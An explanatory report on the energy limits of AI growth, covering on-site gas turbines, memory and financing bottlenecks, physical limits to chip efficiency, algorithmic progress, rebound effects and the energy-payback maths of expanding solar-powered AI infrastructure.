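A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines needs spares because turbines break down and need maintenance. A typical turbine is available for 85 to 95% of the year, while data centres aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten will be running only 60% of the time. With 13 turbines, the site would still be short of power for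 about 27 hours a year. It would need 16 to reduce that to less than five minutes, and even 16 would not be enough if they all depended on one gas pipeline and it failed.

A grid also needs spare plants, but it shares them among millions of customers. An isolated data centre has to buy its own, so during a turbine shortage every gigawatt of AI uses up 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating equipment.

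AI chips also change their power use faster than turbines can follow. In one documented case, the power use of a block of training hardware rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine can change its output by about half its capacity in a minute. Batteries can cover the difference, but they add to the cost.

With less reliable turbines, the need for spare equipment raises the cost of on-site power to between $180 and $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large grid customers in some states. AI companies could afford this. A one-gigawatt site running at full power and paying $200 rather than $80 per megawatt-hour would spend about a billion dollars more a year, roughly what it would lose by opening six weeks late. On-site gas therefore makes financial sense if it lets a site open more than a few weeks sooner, but it may save no time when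 large turbines take five years or more to arrive.

Many planned on-site power projects may never be completed. In February 2026, satellite images of sites with 50 gigawatts of planned on-site power showed that construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity and only about 5% was complete. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centres.

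These findings weaken one of Epoch's remedies, but Epoch's and the IEA's overall forecasts are closer than their tone suggests. The IEA expects the world to add 90 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, which would bring the total to about 120, and Epoch and EPRI jointly judged more than 100 gigawatts plausible. Epoch and the IEA disagree mainly over whether the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts if companies were willing to pay for it.

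Under either forecast, growth would slow sharply. If AI's 30 gigawatts kept doubling every year, they would pass 900 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The supply of power equipment is one reason to expect slower growth than that, but it may not be the main one.

### Memory, packaging and money

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Manufacturers could not keep up with demand, and memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

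Analysts estimate that the current supply of this memory is enough for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. The IEA already expects the industry to grow at close to that rate, so solving every power problem now would not let AI expand much faster before 2028. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished unit, was another bottleneck in 2025 and remains one.

Memory shortages limit how much AI hardware can be built worldwide, while power shortages mostly limit where companies can use it and how soon. A company that can't get power in Virginia may be able to get it in Texas or Norway, but moving doesn't help if manufacturers haven't made enough memory.

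Rising turbine prices show that power is scarce, but memory prices suggest that the shortage has not stopped companies from wanting more chips. Companies would hardly pay ten times as much for the memory to make more chips if they had large numbers they could not plug in.

Money could run short before either. The largest data centre owners and the companies that rent out AI chips planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than the year before. That spending uses nearly all the cash their businesses generate, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. The World Energy Outlook projects another $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030. At $40 to $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 80 to 100 gigawatts, about as much as the IEA expects the industry to build.

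Investors have become choosier. Between the start of 2026 and the Outlook's publication in November, one fund of "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, lost more than 43% of its value, while a broader data centre fund gained 9%, according to Asianet Newsable. Neoclouds have less income from other businesses, so a fall in their share prices makes it harder for them to pay for construction.

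Money may become a tighter limit as projects grow. Epoch estimates that total AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. The leading developers have recently quadrupled their computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't increase that share, sustaining that pace would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

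Investors also have to wait longer to learn whether larger projects will pay off. In 2025, Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it, as companies move from buying chips to building power plants and then chip factories. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, as long as many grid connections take. Investors will probably want some returns before paying for the next step, so Epoch expected the longer waits to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

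### How much of the demand is real?

Power may also look scarcer than it is because many requests for it are speculative, and companies will build far less than they have asked to connect. In December 2024, large customers in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, were waiting for 63 gigawatts of grid connections. By January 2026 they were waiting for more than 230 gigawatts, in a state whose record demand was about 85 gigawatts.

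The data centres that companies do build will use less power than the companies asked for. EPRI found that large cloud companies' sites used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, and smaller sites shared by several companies used 57%. A speaker in an interview for Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says that early estimates of AI's energy use were too high because they assumed every chip ran at peak power all the time.

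A 230-gigawatt queue of connection requests is poor evidence of a shortage that size. The IEA avoids this problem by basing its projections on server shipments instead.

Inflated demand can still cause delays. Grid operators have to study requests for projects that will never be built, and turbine manufacturers can't tell which orders depend on a boom that may end. To discourage speculation, utilities and regulators in 24 American states have approved or proposed requirements such as deposits, exit fees and minimum bills that can run for up to 20 years. These requirements also protect other customers from paying for power lines to a data centre that never opens.

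### The United States and China

China can add power much faster than the United States. According to a policy paper by Anthropic, China brought more than 400 gigawatts of rated capacity onto its grid in one year, while the United States added several dozen. Some people in the industry, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that China will therefore win the race to build advanced AI.

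So far, most AI computing power is outside China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. American demand for electricity was nearly flat for two decades, so slow growth in supply is weak evidence that the country can't build more. Epoch also points out that China has fewer and worse AI chips, and more electricity does not make up for that. Chinese officials have warned against building too many data centres, and developers there have cancelled many projects.

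## How far can efficiency replace additional power?

Better chips and software let AI do more with the same electricity. Ordinary chips could probably become around a hundred times as efficient as the B200, and software may have much more room to improve. Whether AI then uses less electricity depends on how much more computation companies do.

### The least energy a computation needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1. One way to derive this Landauer limit is to imagine a bit made of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule sits in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without knowing what it was before. To do that, we take out the partition, so that the molecule can be anywhere, and push a piston in from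 the right until the molecule is in the left half. If the box stays at a temperature *T*, squeezing a one-molecule gas from a volume *V* into half that volume takes work of at least

$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The molecule has no more energy afterwards, because its temperature has not changed, so all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

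The second law of thermodynamics sets the same minimum heat for erasing a bit in any kind of memory. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which at temperature *T* requires releasing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat into them.

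This calculation assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer could only approach the limit by working very slowly. At 3 kelvin the limit is a hundredth of its value at room temperature, but cooling a data centre on Earth that far would save no energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy moving the heat back to room temperature as the colder chips saved.

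Nvidia's B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic on 1,000 watts, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation. That is 77 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but an operation erases more than one bit. It takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps only one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Ten erasures need 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J, so an ideal chip could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, and the B200 uses about 8 million times the minimum. (Davidson and colleagues get about 3 million, because they assume a slightly better chip.)

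Even so, ten is a low count, because ordinary circuits discard information at almost every step of a multiplication. A conventional chip would therefore have a higher minimum.

### Why real chips use so much more

Today's chips use CMOS, a kind of transistor circuit that represents a 1 by charging a short wire and a 0 by draining it. Each time the charge drains, its energy turns into heat.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures for Nvidia's H100 that help to explain the gap. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, and a typical chip switches about a tenth of its transistors in each cycle. One operation therefore involves about 15,000 switching events, while an ideal circuit might erase only 20 bits. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation, so each switching event, with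 its share of the wiring and everything else on the chip, uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, which is 16,000 times the Landauer limit.

The chip has this many transistors partly so that it can do different kinds of work. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. Many of the others handle different number formats or control what the chip does next. A more specialised chip could omit some of them, but it would have fewer uses.

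Some of the energy per switch is needed for reliability. Heat makes a chip jitter, and the chance that this jitter flips a bit protected by an energy barrier *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit stores nothing. An H100 makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. By this rough formula, it would make about 60 errors a second with a barrier of 40 *kT*, and about one every three months with a barrier of 60 *kT*. Reliable computing therefore takes about 60 *kT* per switch, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues allow.

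The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, and today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. A transistor can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, which would cut the energy by a factor of nearly 400. But at that voltage, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, too small a difference for complex circuits to work reliably. Higher voltages also push current through faster, so running a chip faster takes more energy. One analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

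Moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic. A 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J by itself, but fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² J. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as operating on it. Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it.

### How much better ordinary chips could get

Ho and colleagues used this kind of accounting to estimate how efficient a CMOS chip could ever be. They set a plausible range for each factor, such as the energy per switch, the number of switches, the voltage and the length of the wires. They drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to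 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true limit could easily be about 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The B200 has already achieved part of this improvement. It performs 2.25 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so efficiency can still improve by a factor of about 130. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, the recent pace that Epoch AI measured, chips will reach the limit in about 15 years. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues report for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, it would take 19 years.

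Progress could also stop well short of that. The estimate is an optimistic limit because it mostly counts wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out the longer connections to memory. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that the spacing between transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Some of the recent improvement also came from using less precise numbers, first with 16 bits, then 8 and now sometimes 4, and developers can't reduce the precision many more times.

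Computing capacity at the largest AI sites is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about four years of growth would use up a 130-fold gain in efficiency.

If chips keep getting cheaper but stop getting more efficient, electricity will make up a larger share of AI companies' computing costs. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the same chip cost $1,000, electricity would be three-quarters of the combined cost, and cheaper manufacturing could lower the price of computation only a little further.

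### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* (Sandia News, from an American national laboratory) argues that computers will eventually need this approach to keep improving.

An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so when the output is 0, the gate has lost information about its inputs. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores all three.

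A computer built this way would soon fill its memory with intermediate results. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* describes a solution that Charles Bennett published in 1973. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state. After adding 3 and 5, for example, it would copy the 8 and then undo the addition to recover the two original numbers, which an ordinary computer usually discards.

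To save much energy, a reversible circuit has to raise and lower its voltages gradually, so that most of the energy flows back into the power supply for reuse instead of being lost as heat after every step. Engineers call this adiabatic logic. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026), there is no fundamental lower limit to the energy a reversible gate loses.

Reversible circuits must run more slowly to save energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, puts the trade-off at roughly one for one, so a chip running at half the speed uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley of Vaire Computing, a London company, explained to FirstPrinciples that two of these chips would do the work of one fast chip for half the power. At the H100's price, however, a company would spend another $30,000 on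 a chip to save $1,500 of electricity over five years. Slowing chips down to save energy makes sense only if chips are very cheap or power is very scarce. Reversible circuits also lose part of the energy saving to the extra wires and steps they need to keep track of intermediate results.

Vaire has built a working test chip, Ice River, that reuses energy. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip's logic was simple, mostly adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. Earley told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the company had put most of its effort into the part that recycles the energy.

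DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. He attributes this mainly to the inductors, the coils that hold energy between steps, because they lose too much of it. His proposed superconducting inductors would suit small chips that use less than a fifth of a watt to control quantum computers. Converting Nvidia's B200 AI chip would take hundreds of layers of superconducting material. The 30% saving is on adders, which are much simpler than AI chips, and reversible computing is unlikely to reduce AI's need for power plants in the next decade.

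### The human brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for 1.5 billion brains. The brain shows that general intelligence on 20 watts is physically possible, but not that anyone can build it from silicon. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, uses this comparison to argue for new kinds of hardware modelled on natural systems.

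The difference between brains and AI is largest in learning. A brain uses about 5,300 kWh in its first 30 years, roughly what an American household uses in six months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 77 GWh, nearly 15,000 times as much. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations. If that is right, the training run needs 100 times as many operations and uses about 150 times as much energy per operation, counting the whole data centre.

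Nobody knows how many operations a brain does, since neurons don't do arithmetic, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The 5,300 kWh figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain. On the other hand, a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and copies of the trained model can serve hundreds of millions of people, whereas every human has to start learning from scratch.

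For some tasks, the brain has no energy advantage over AI. Someone who takes three minutes to write a 100-word message uses about 1 Wh of brain energy. A chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to write the same message, including a share of the energy used to develop it.

### Better algorithms

Software has improved much faster than chips. Researchers measure software progress by the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, which falls as they find better algorithms and data.

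Comparing abilities over time is difficult because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, places models and tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It then separates improvements due to larger training runs from those due to software, and finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, so training a model of the same ability takes about an eighth as much energy as it did the year before. A model that needed 77 GWh to train would need about 9 GWh a year later and 1 GWh the year after that.

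Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold fall each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for models from 2023 to 2025. It looks at how little computation later developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Wasteful models are easy to improve on, so the sixfold figure is probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

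Anthropic's own figures also suggest rapid progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits better algorithms. Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. For example, Kaplan's data, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

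Anthropic could need a lot of power even if its training runs are small, and Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with the size of the run, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company without enough power for large runs would miss part of the benefit of such methods. Davidson thinks this matters little to the progress companies measure for themselves, because they probably measure it every few months.

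Davidson and colleagues estimate that training software could become about 10¹³ times as efficient before it reached physical limits. They call their essay a rough research note, and they start by comparing AI training with human learning. In early 2025, they assumed that GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations to train. Human learning takes about 10²⁴, so software that matched people would be 10⁵ times as efficient, if each operation was as useful as one in a brain. They then multiply this by between 10⁴ and 10¹², because people spend little of their lives studying, have to communicate through language, and have brains that evolution never optimised for learning from data. The total improvement is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with 10¹³ in the middle.

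That estimate now looks too high for the improvement that remains. Anthropic's frontier models need only about a thousandth of the 10²⁹ operations that the essay assumed. The same reasoning starting from 10²⁶ gives a factor of 10¹⁰. If software improved sixfold each year, it would reach that limit in 13 years. But most of the 10¹⁰ comes from the estimated range for how far software could improve on the brain, which is little more than an informed guess.

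### When efficiency lowers total energy use

Total energy use is the amount of computation multiplied by the energy each operation takes. If chips become 40% more efficient in a year and companies do 20% more computation, energy use falls by 14%. If they do 40% more, it stays the same. At the largest AI sites, computation has been growing far faster than 40% a year.

Efficiency can itself cause some of this growth, because it makes computation cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If a new chip does twice as much computation for the same price and power, the cost and energy of each task both halve.

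| Price elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | doubles | stays the same |
| 1.5 | rises 2.8-fold | rises by 41% |

If the new chip instead halved only the electricity used per task, total energy use would fall by nearly half. Power is about 7% of the cost of running an AI data centre, so each task would become less than 4% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people would run only about 6% more tasks. AI's rebound effect therefore comes mostly from getting more computation out of each expensive chip, and only slightly from lower electricity costs.

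No one has reliably measured the elasticity of demand for AI, but demand has clearly grown faster than efficiency so far. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task, the number of tasks would have risen at least 15-fold. It probably rose less, because many users have moved to agents and other tasks that take more energy. Some of the growth in demand would have happened without lower costs, because the models gained new abilities.

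For the next few years, a memory shortage makes a fall in energy use even less likely. Manufacturers can't make enough memory for all the chips that companies want, so a better algorithm mostly frees chips for other work, and they keep drawing power. Efficiency would start to reduce AI's electricity use once companies had more chips than they could profitably use.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) examines when efficiency gains would outweigh growth in demand over a longer period, covering the United States up to 2050. It adds AI computing to GCAM, a model that researchers use to project how the economy, energy supply and climate will affect each other. If the energy used per operation never fell, AI data centres would use about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

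The study then models two paths for efficiency. On the rapid path, efficiency doubles every 2.3 years until 2035 and then levels off. On the slow path, it rises by about 180% per decade, or 11% a year. Both paths bring electricity use below the baseline, but the rapid path brings it so low that the study presents the result only as an implausible extreme case.

Income elasticity matters most in the model. It is the percentage by which demand for AI computing rises when incomes rise by 1%. Raising it from the baseline of 2.5 to 3.5 increases electricity use in 2050 by about 150%, and lowering it to 1.6 cuts that use by more than half. Demand overtakes efficiency at moderately high elasticities on the slow path, but only at very high ones on the rapid path, and then mostly after efficiency stops improving.

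This model is reasonable for a mature industry, but it doesn't describe the present boom. If incomes rise by 2% a year, an income elasticity of 2.5 means that AI computing grows by only 5% a year. People are using more AI mainly because it can do more, which the model cannot represent.

The study also finds that price has little effect, since varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changes electricity use by at most 5%. But that test held efficiency fixed, so the price of AI computing would have changed little. The result therefore doesn't show how much more computing people would use if it became ten times cheaper.

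### Economic growth and energy demand

AI could also raise energy use outside data centres by making the economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would add between 1% and 4% to world energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. At today's level of supply, that is 6 to 24 exajoules a year. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 3.4 exajoules of electricity in 2030, so AI could add more to energy demand through economic growth than through its own consumption.

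Energy demand rises more slowly than output when growth comes from activities that need little extra energy. The IEA expects AI to help mainly knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. A law firm that uses AI to handle twice as many contracts may not need a bigger office, while a steelworks that doubles its output needs nearly twice as much energy. If AI added 5% to world output, and energy demand rose by 0.5% for every 1% increase in output, the world would need 2.5% more energy.

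AI could also save energy, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is in the middle of the range for the extra demand, so on balance AI could either raise or lower energy use outside data centres.

These estimates are for an economy in which AI mostly helps people do office work. If AI and robots were building mines, factories and power plants, much more of the growth would be in the parts of the economy that use the most energy. Even if a robot's software became a million times more efficient, the robot would still need energy to lift a solar panel, and the factory making the panel's glass would still need heat to melt it.

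## How does energy payback limit the speed of expansion?

An energy supply that powers its own expansion can grow only as fast as its energy payback time allows. If solar panels take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, a fleet of them needs at least eight months to double, even if all its output goes into making more panels. This limit applies only to a fleet that gets no outside energy. For years, the solar industry grew faster than its own output could have supported because coal and gas plants supplied the difference.

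### Deriving the growth rate

Take a fleet of solar panels that delivers *P* units of energy a year. If the payback time is *T* years, new panels that deliver one unit a year take *T* units to build. The owner puts a share *s* of the output into new panels, which adds *sP*/*T* to the fleet's annual output. Old panels also wear out. If they last *L* years on average, the fleet loses about *P*/*L* of its annual output each year. The net change is

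$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{sP}{T} - \frac{P}{L} = \left(\frac{s}{T} - \frac{1}{L}\right)P$$

so the energy supply grows exponentially at a rate *g* = *s*/*T* − 1/*L*.

The fleet can grow at a rate of at most 1/*T*, where *T* is the energy payback time, and it reaches that rate only if the owner reinvests all the energy (*s* = 1) and the panels never wear out. If the panels last *L* years, the fleet stays the same size when *s*/*T* equals 1/*L*. The owner must therefore reinvest a share *T*/*L* of the energy, which is 1 divided by the EROI, to keep the fleet from shrinking.

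Suppose the payback time is one year, the panels last 25 years, and half of their electricity runs AI computation and half makes new panels. The electricity supply then grows at a rate of 0.5/1 − 1/25 = 0.46 a year and doubles in about 18 months. Replacing worn-out panels takes 4% of the output.

This calculation slightly underestimates the growth rate, because it assumes that one panel in 25 fails every year regardless of age. If every panel lasted exactly 25 years, a fast-growing fleet would have hardly any old panels to replace, and the growth rate would be almost 0.50.

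It is also optimistic, because it assumes that a new panel starts working as soon as the energy to make it is available. Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, add an average construction time, *B*. Their result simplifies to

$$\left(g + \frac{1}{L}\right)(1 + gB) = \frac{s}{T}$$

which is the earlier formula when *B* is zero. A construction time of three months lengthens the doubling time in the example from 18 months to 20, and a construction time of one year lengthens it to 25.

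### Adding the chips and robots

The one-year payback time covers only the power source. A self-sustaining AI economy would also have to build the computers that use half the electricity, and the robots that do the work.

The price of a data centre gives a rough idea of its embodied energy. The world uses about 600 exajoules a year to produce somewhat more than $100 trillion of output, or roughly 5 MJ of primary energy per dollar. At the IEA's figure of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a data centre would embody about 62,000 kWh of primary energy per kilowatt. A grid that turns 30% of its primary energy into electricity would generate about 19,000 kWh from that, enough to run the data centre at full power for about two years. This estimate is probably too high, since much of the price of an AI chip pays for design work and profit, which use little energy. If the true figure is a quarter of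 the estimate, the data centre embodies about six months of its own electricity use.

Let *c* be the share of output that goes to computing, *H* the embodied energy of the hardware in years of its own electricity use, and *M* its lifetime. Each unit of new supply now needs *T* for the panels and *cH* for the computers. The economy also has to replace worn-out hardware, so the growth rate becomes

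$$g = \frac{1 - c - T/L - cH/M}{T + cH}$$

If *c* is one half and hardware lasts five years, an *H* of six months reduces the growth rate from 0.46 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time to about 25 months. If *H* is two years, the growth rate is 0.13 and doubling takes more than five years. Making the computers would then take as much energy as making the panels that power them, and replacing old computers would use a fifth of all the electricity.

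Robots probably add much less, provided they last. At 5 MJ per dollar, the $30,000 humanoid robot in *The AI industrial explosion* would embody the equivalent of about 12,500 kWh of electricity. That robot does work worth $260,000 a year. Large solar plants cost an average of €617 (about $670) per kilowatt in 2023, according to figures in the *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. Even if that entire cost were labour, one robot could build nearly 400 kilowatts a year. Spread over three years of building, its embodied energy would come to about 11 kWh per kilowatt of panels, which the panels would produce in four days on a European roof.

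But if the robot lasted only a week, a case Timothy B. Lee worries about, it would add about 1,700 kWh per kilowatt and lengthen the payback time by more than a year and a half. Replacing the worn-out elbow motor instead of the whole robot would avoid most of that increase.

### Why a high EROI can leave no surplus

A growing fleet needs energy for its additions as well as its replacements. The share of output left for other uses is

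$$1 - \frac{1}{\text{EROI}} - gT$$

Panels with a payback time of one year and a lifetime of 25 years have an EROI of 25. If the fleet stays the same size, replacing old panels takes 4% of its output and leaves 96% for other uses. If the fleet doubles every year, only 27% is left, and if it doubles in a little under nine months, none is left. Each panel still delivers 25 times the energy used to make it, but most of that energy arrives years after it is needed to build the next panels.

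A fleet of panels with a lower EROI can grow faster. A panel that repaid its embodied energy in ten weeks (0.2 years) and lasted two years would have an EROI of only 10. But if half the fleet's output were reinvested, the fleet would grow at a continuous rate of 200% a year and double about every four months.

Kessides and Wade found a similar contrast between coal and wind, using IEA data from 2002 for power plants in Japan. Both had an EROI of 6. With 20% of net output reinvested, coal power could double in 1.3 years, while wind needed 28.5. (Their formula gives about 1.6 years for coal with the same inputs, but that hardly changes the comparison.)

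Building the coal plant took energy equal to only 0.4% of its lifetime output, and mining and shipping the coal took another 16%, spread over 30 years. The wind farm needed 10.6% of its lifetime output before it produced anything, plus about 6% for upkeep. Its payback time was 3.4 years, compared with less than two months for the coal plant. A wind farm reinvesting 20% of its net output would therefore take 17 years to supply the energy to build another, and by then it would be more than halfway through its life.

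Wind turbines have since improved. Kessides and Wade took an average EROI of 20 from studies of working turbines. At that EROI, the payback time falls to just under a year and the doubling time to 4.8 years.

### Energy cannibalism

Energy researchers noticed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Grimmer and colleagues were among the first to raise it for solar power, arguing that solar equipment should have a short payback time and a long life (according to Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016, *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*).

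*Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) treats all the nuclear plants in the world as one large plant that has to power its own expansion. If the energy payback time is five years and capacity grows by 20% a year, building new plants consumes all the energy that the existing ones produce. The physicist Joshua Pearce called this "cannibalism". The same reasoning applies to greenhouse gases. A low-carbon industry that grows too fast can cause more emissions by building plants than it avoids by running them.

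Pearce calculated that replacing fossil fuels and meeting new demand would require nuclear power to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050. For low-grade uranium ore, he used a payback time of ten years, taken from a 1985 analysis. That payback time limits growth to 10% a year. On these figures, the programme would produce no net energy until its growth slowed.

The formula is sound, but ten years is a poor value for the payback time. Pearce counts the energy used over the plant's entire life cycle, including decades of mining, fuel enrichment and waste storage, as though the industry had to supply it all before the plant opened. Kessides and Wade count only construction and decommissioning in the payback time and treat fuel as a running cost. With data from the nuclear industry and a Swedish power station, they get a payback time of 0.05 years, or 18 days.

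The enrichment method also makes a large difference. The gaseous diffusion plants that the United States then relied on used at least 24 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same amount of separation. A later paper, *Limitations of Nuclear Power as a Sustainable Energy Source*, argues that analysts have made nuclear power look better by leaving out parts of its life cycle. This criticism is fair for lifetime EROI but matters less for the speed of expansion, because a plant can open before the fuel for its later years has been produced.

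Solar power is a better test, because the industry grew faster than its payback time would have allowed without outside energy. One analysis that Louwen and colleagues cite put the sustainable growth rate for panels made from single-crystal silicon at about 7% a year, but installed solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2015. The payback time was around five years in 1992. A fleet with that payback time growing at 45% a year would need nearly twice the energy it produced to make new panels.

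*Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reports calculations by Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University that, five years earlier, the solar industry had used 75% more energy than it produced. In 2012, the electricity from all the world's panels probably exceeded the energy used to make new ones for the first time since the boom began in 2000. Dale and Benson expected the industry's total energy production to catch up with its total energy use between 2015 and 2020.

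Louwen and colleagues used 40 studies published from 1976 to 2014 and found that each doubling of installed solar capacity had reduced the energy needed to make a solar installation by 12 to 13%. In their most realistic scenario, the industry had repaid all the energy it had used by about 2011. Under other assumptions about performance, and allowing for uncertainty in the trend, the date could range from 1997 to 2018.

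The 7% limit was wrong because it treated the payback time as fixed. An industry can grow faster than 1/*T* for years and still produce more energy than it uses overall if *T* then falls or growth slows, but other sources have to supply the energy in the meantime. Kessides and Wade make the same point about wind power. With the technology available before 2002, wind could have grown by at most 23% a year on its own energy, but it grew by 28 to 42% a year between 1998 and 2002.

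The solar industry no longer seems to need a net supply of energy from other sources to grow. Fraunhofer ISE reports that the world added about 602 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024 to the 1,555 gigawatts it already had. With a payback time of one year, making the new panels took about a third of the energy the whole fleet produced that year.

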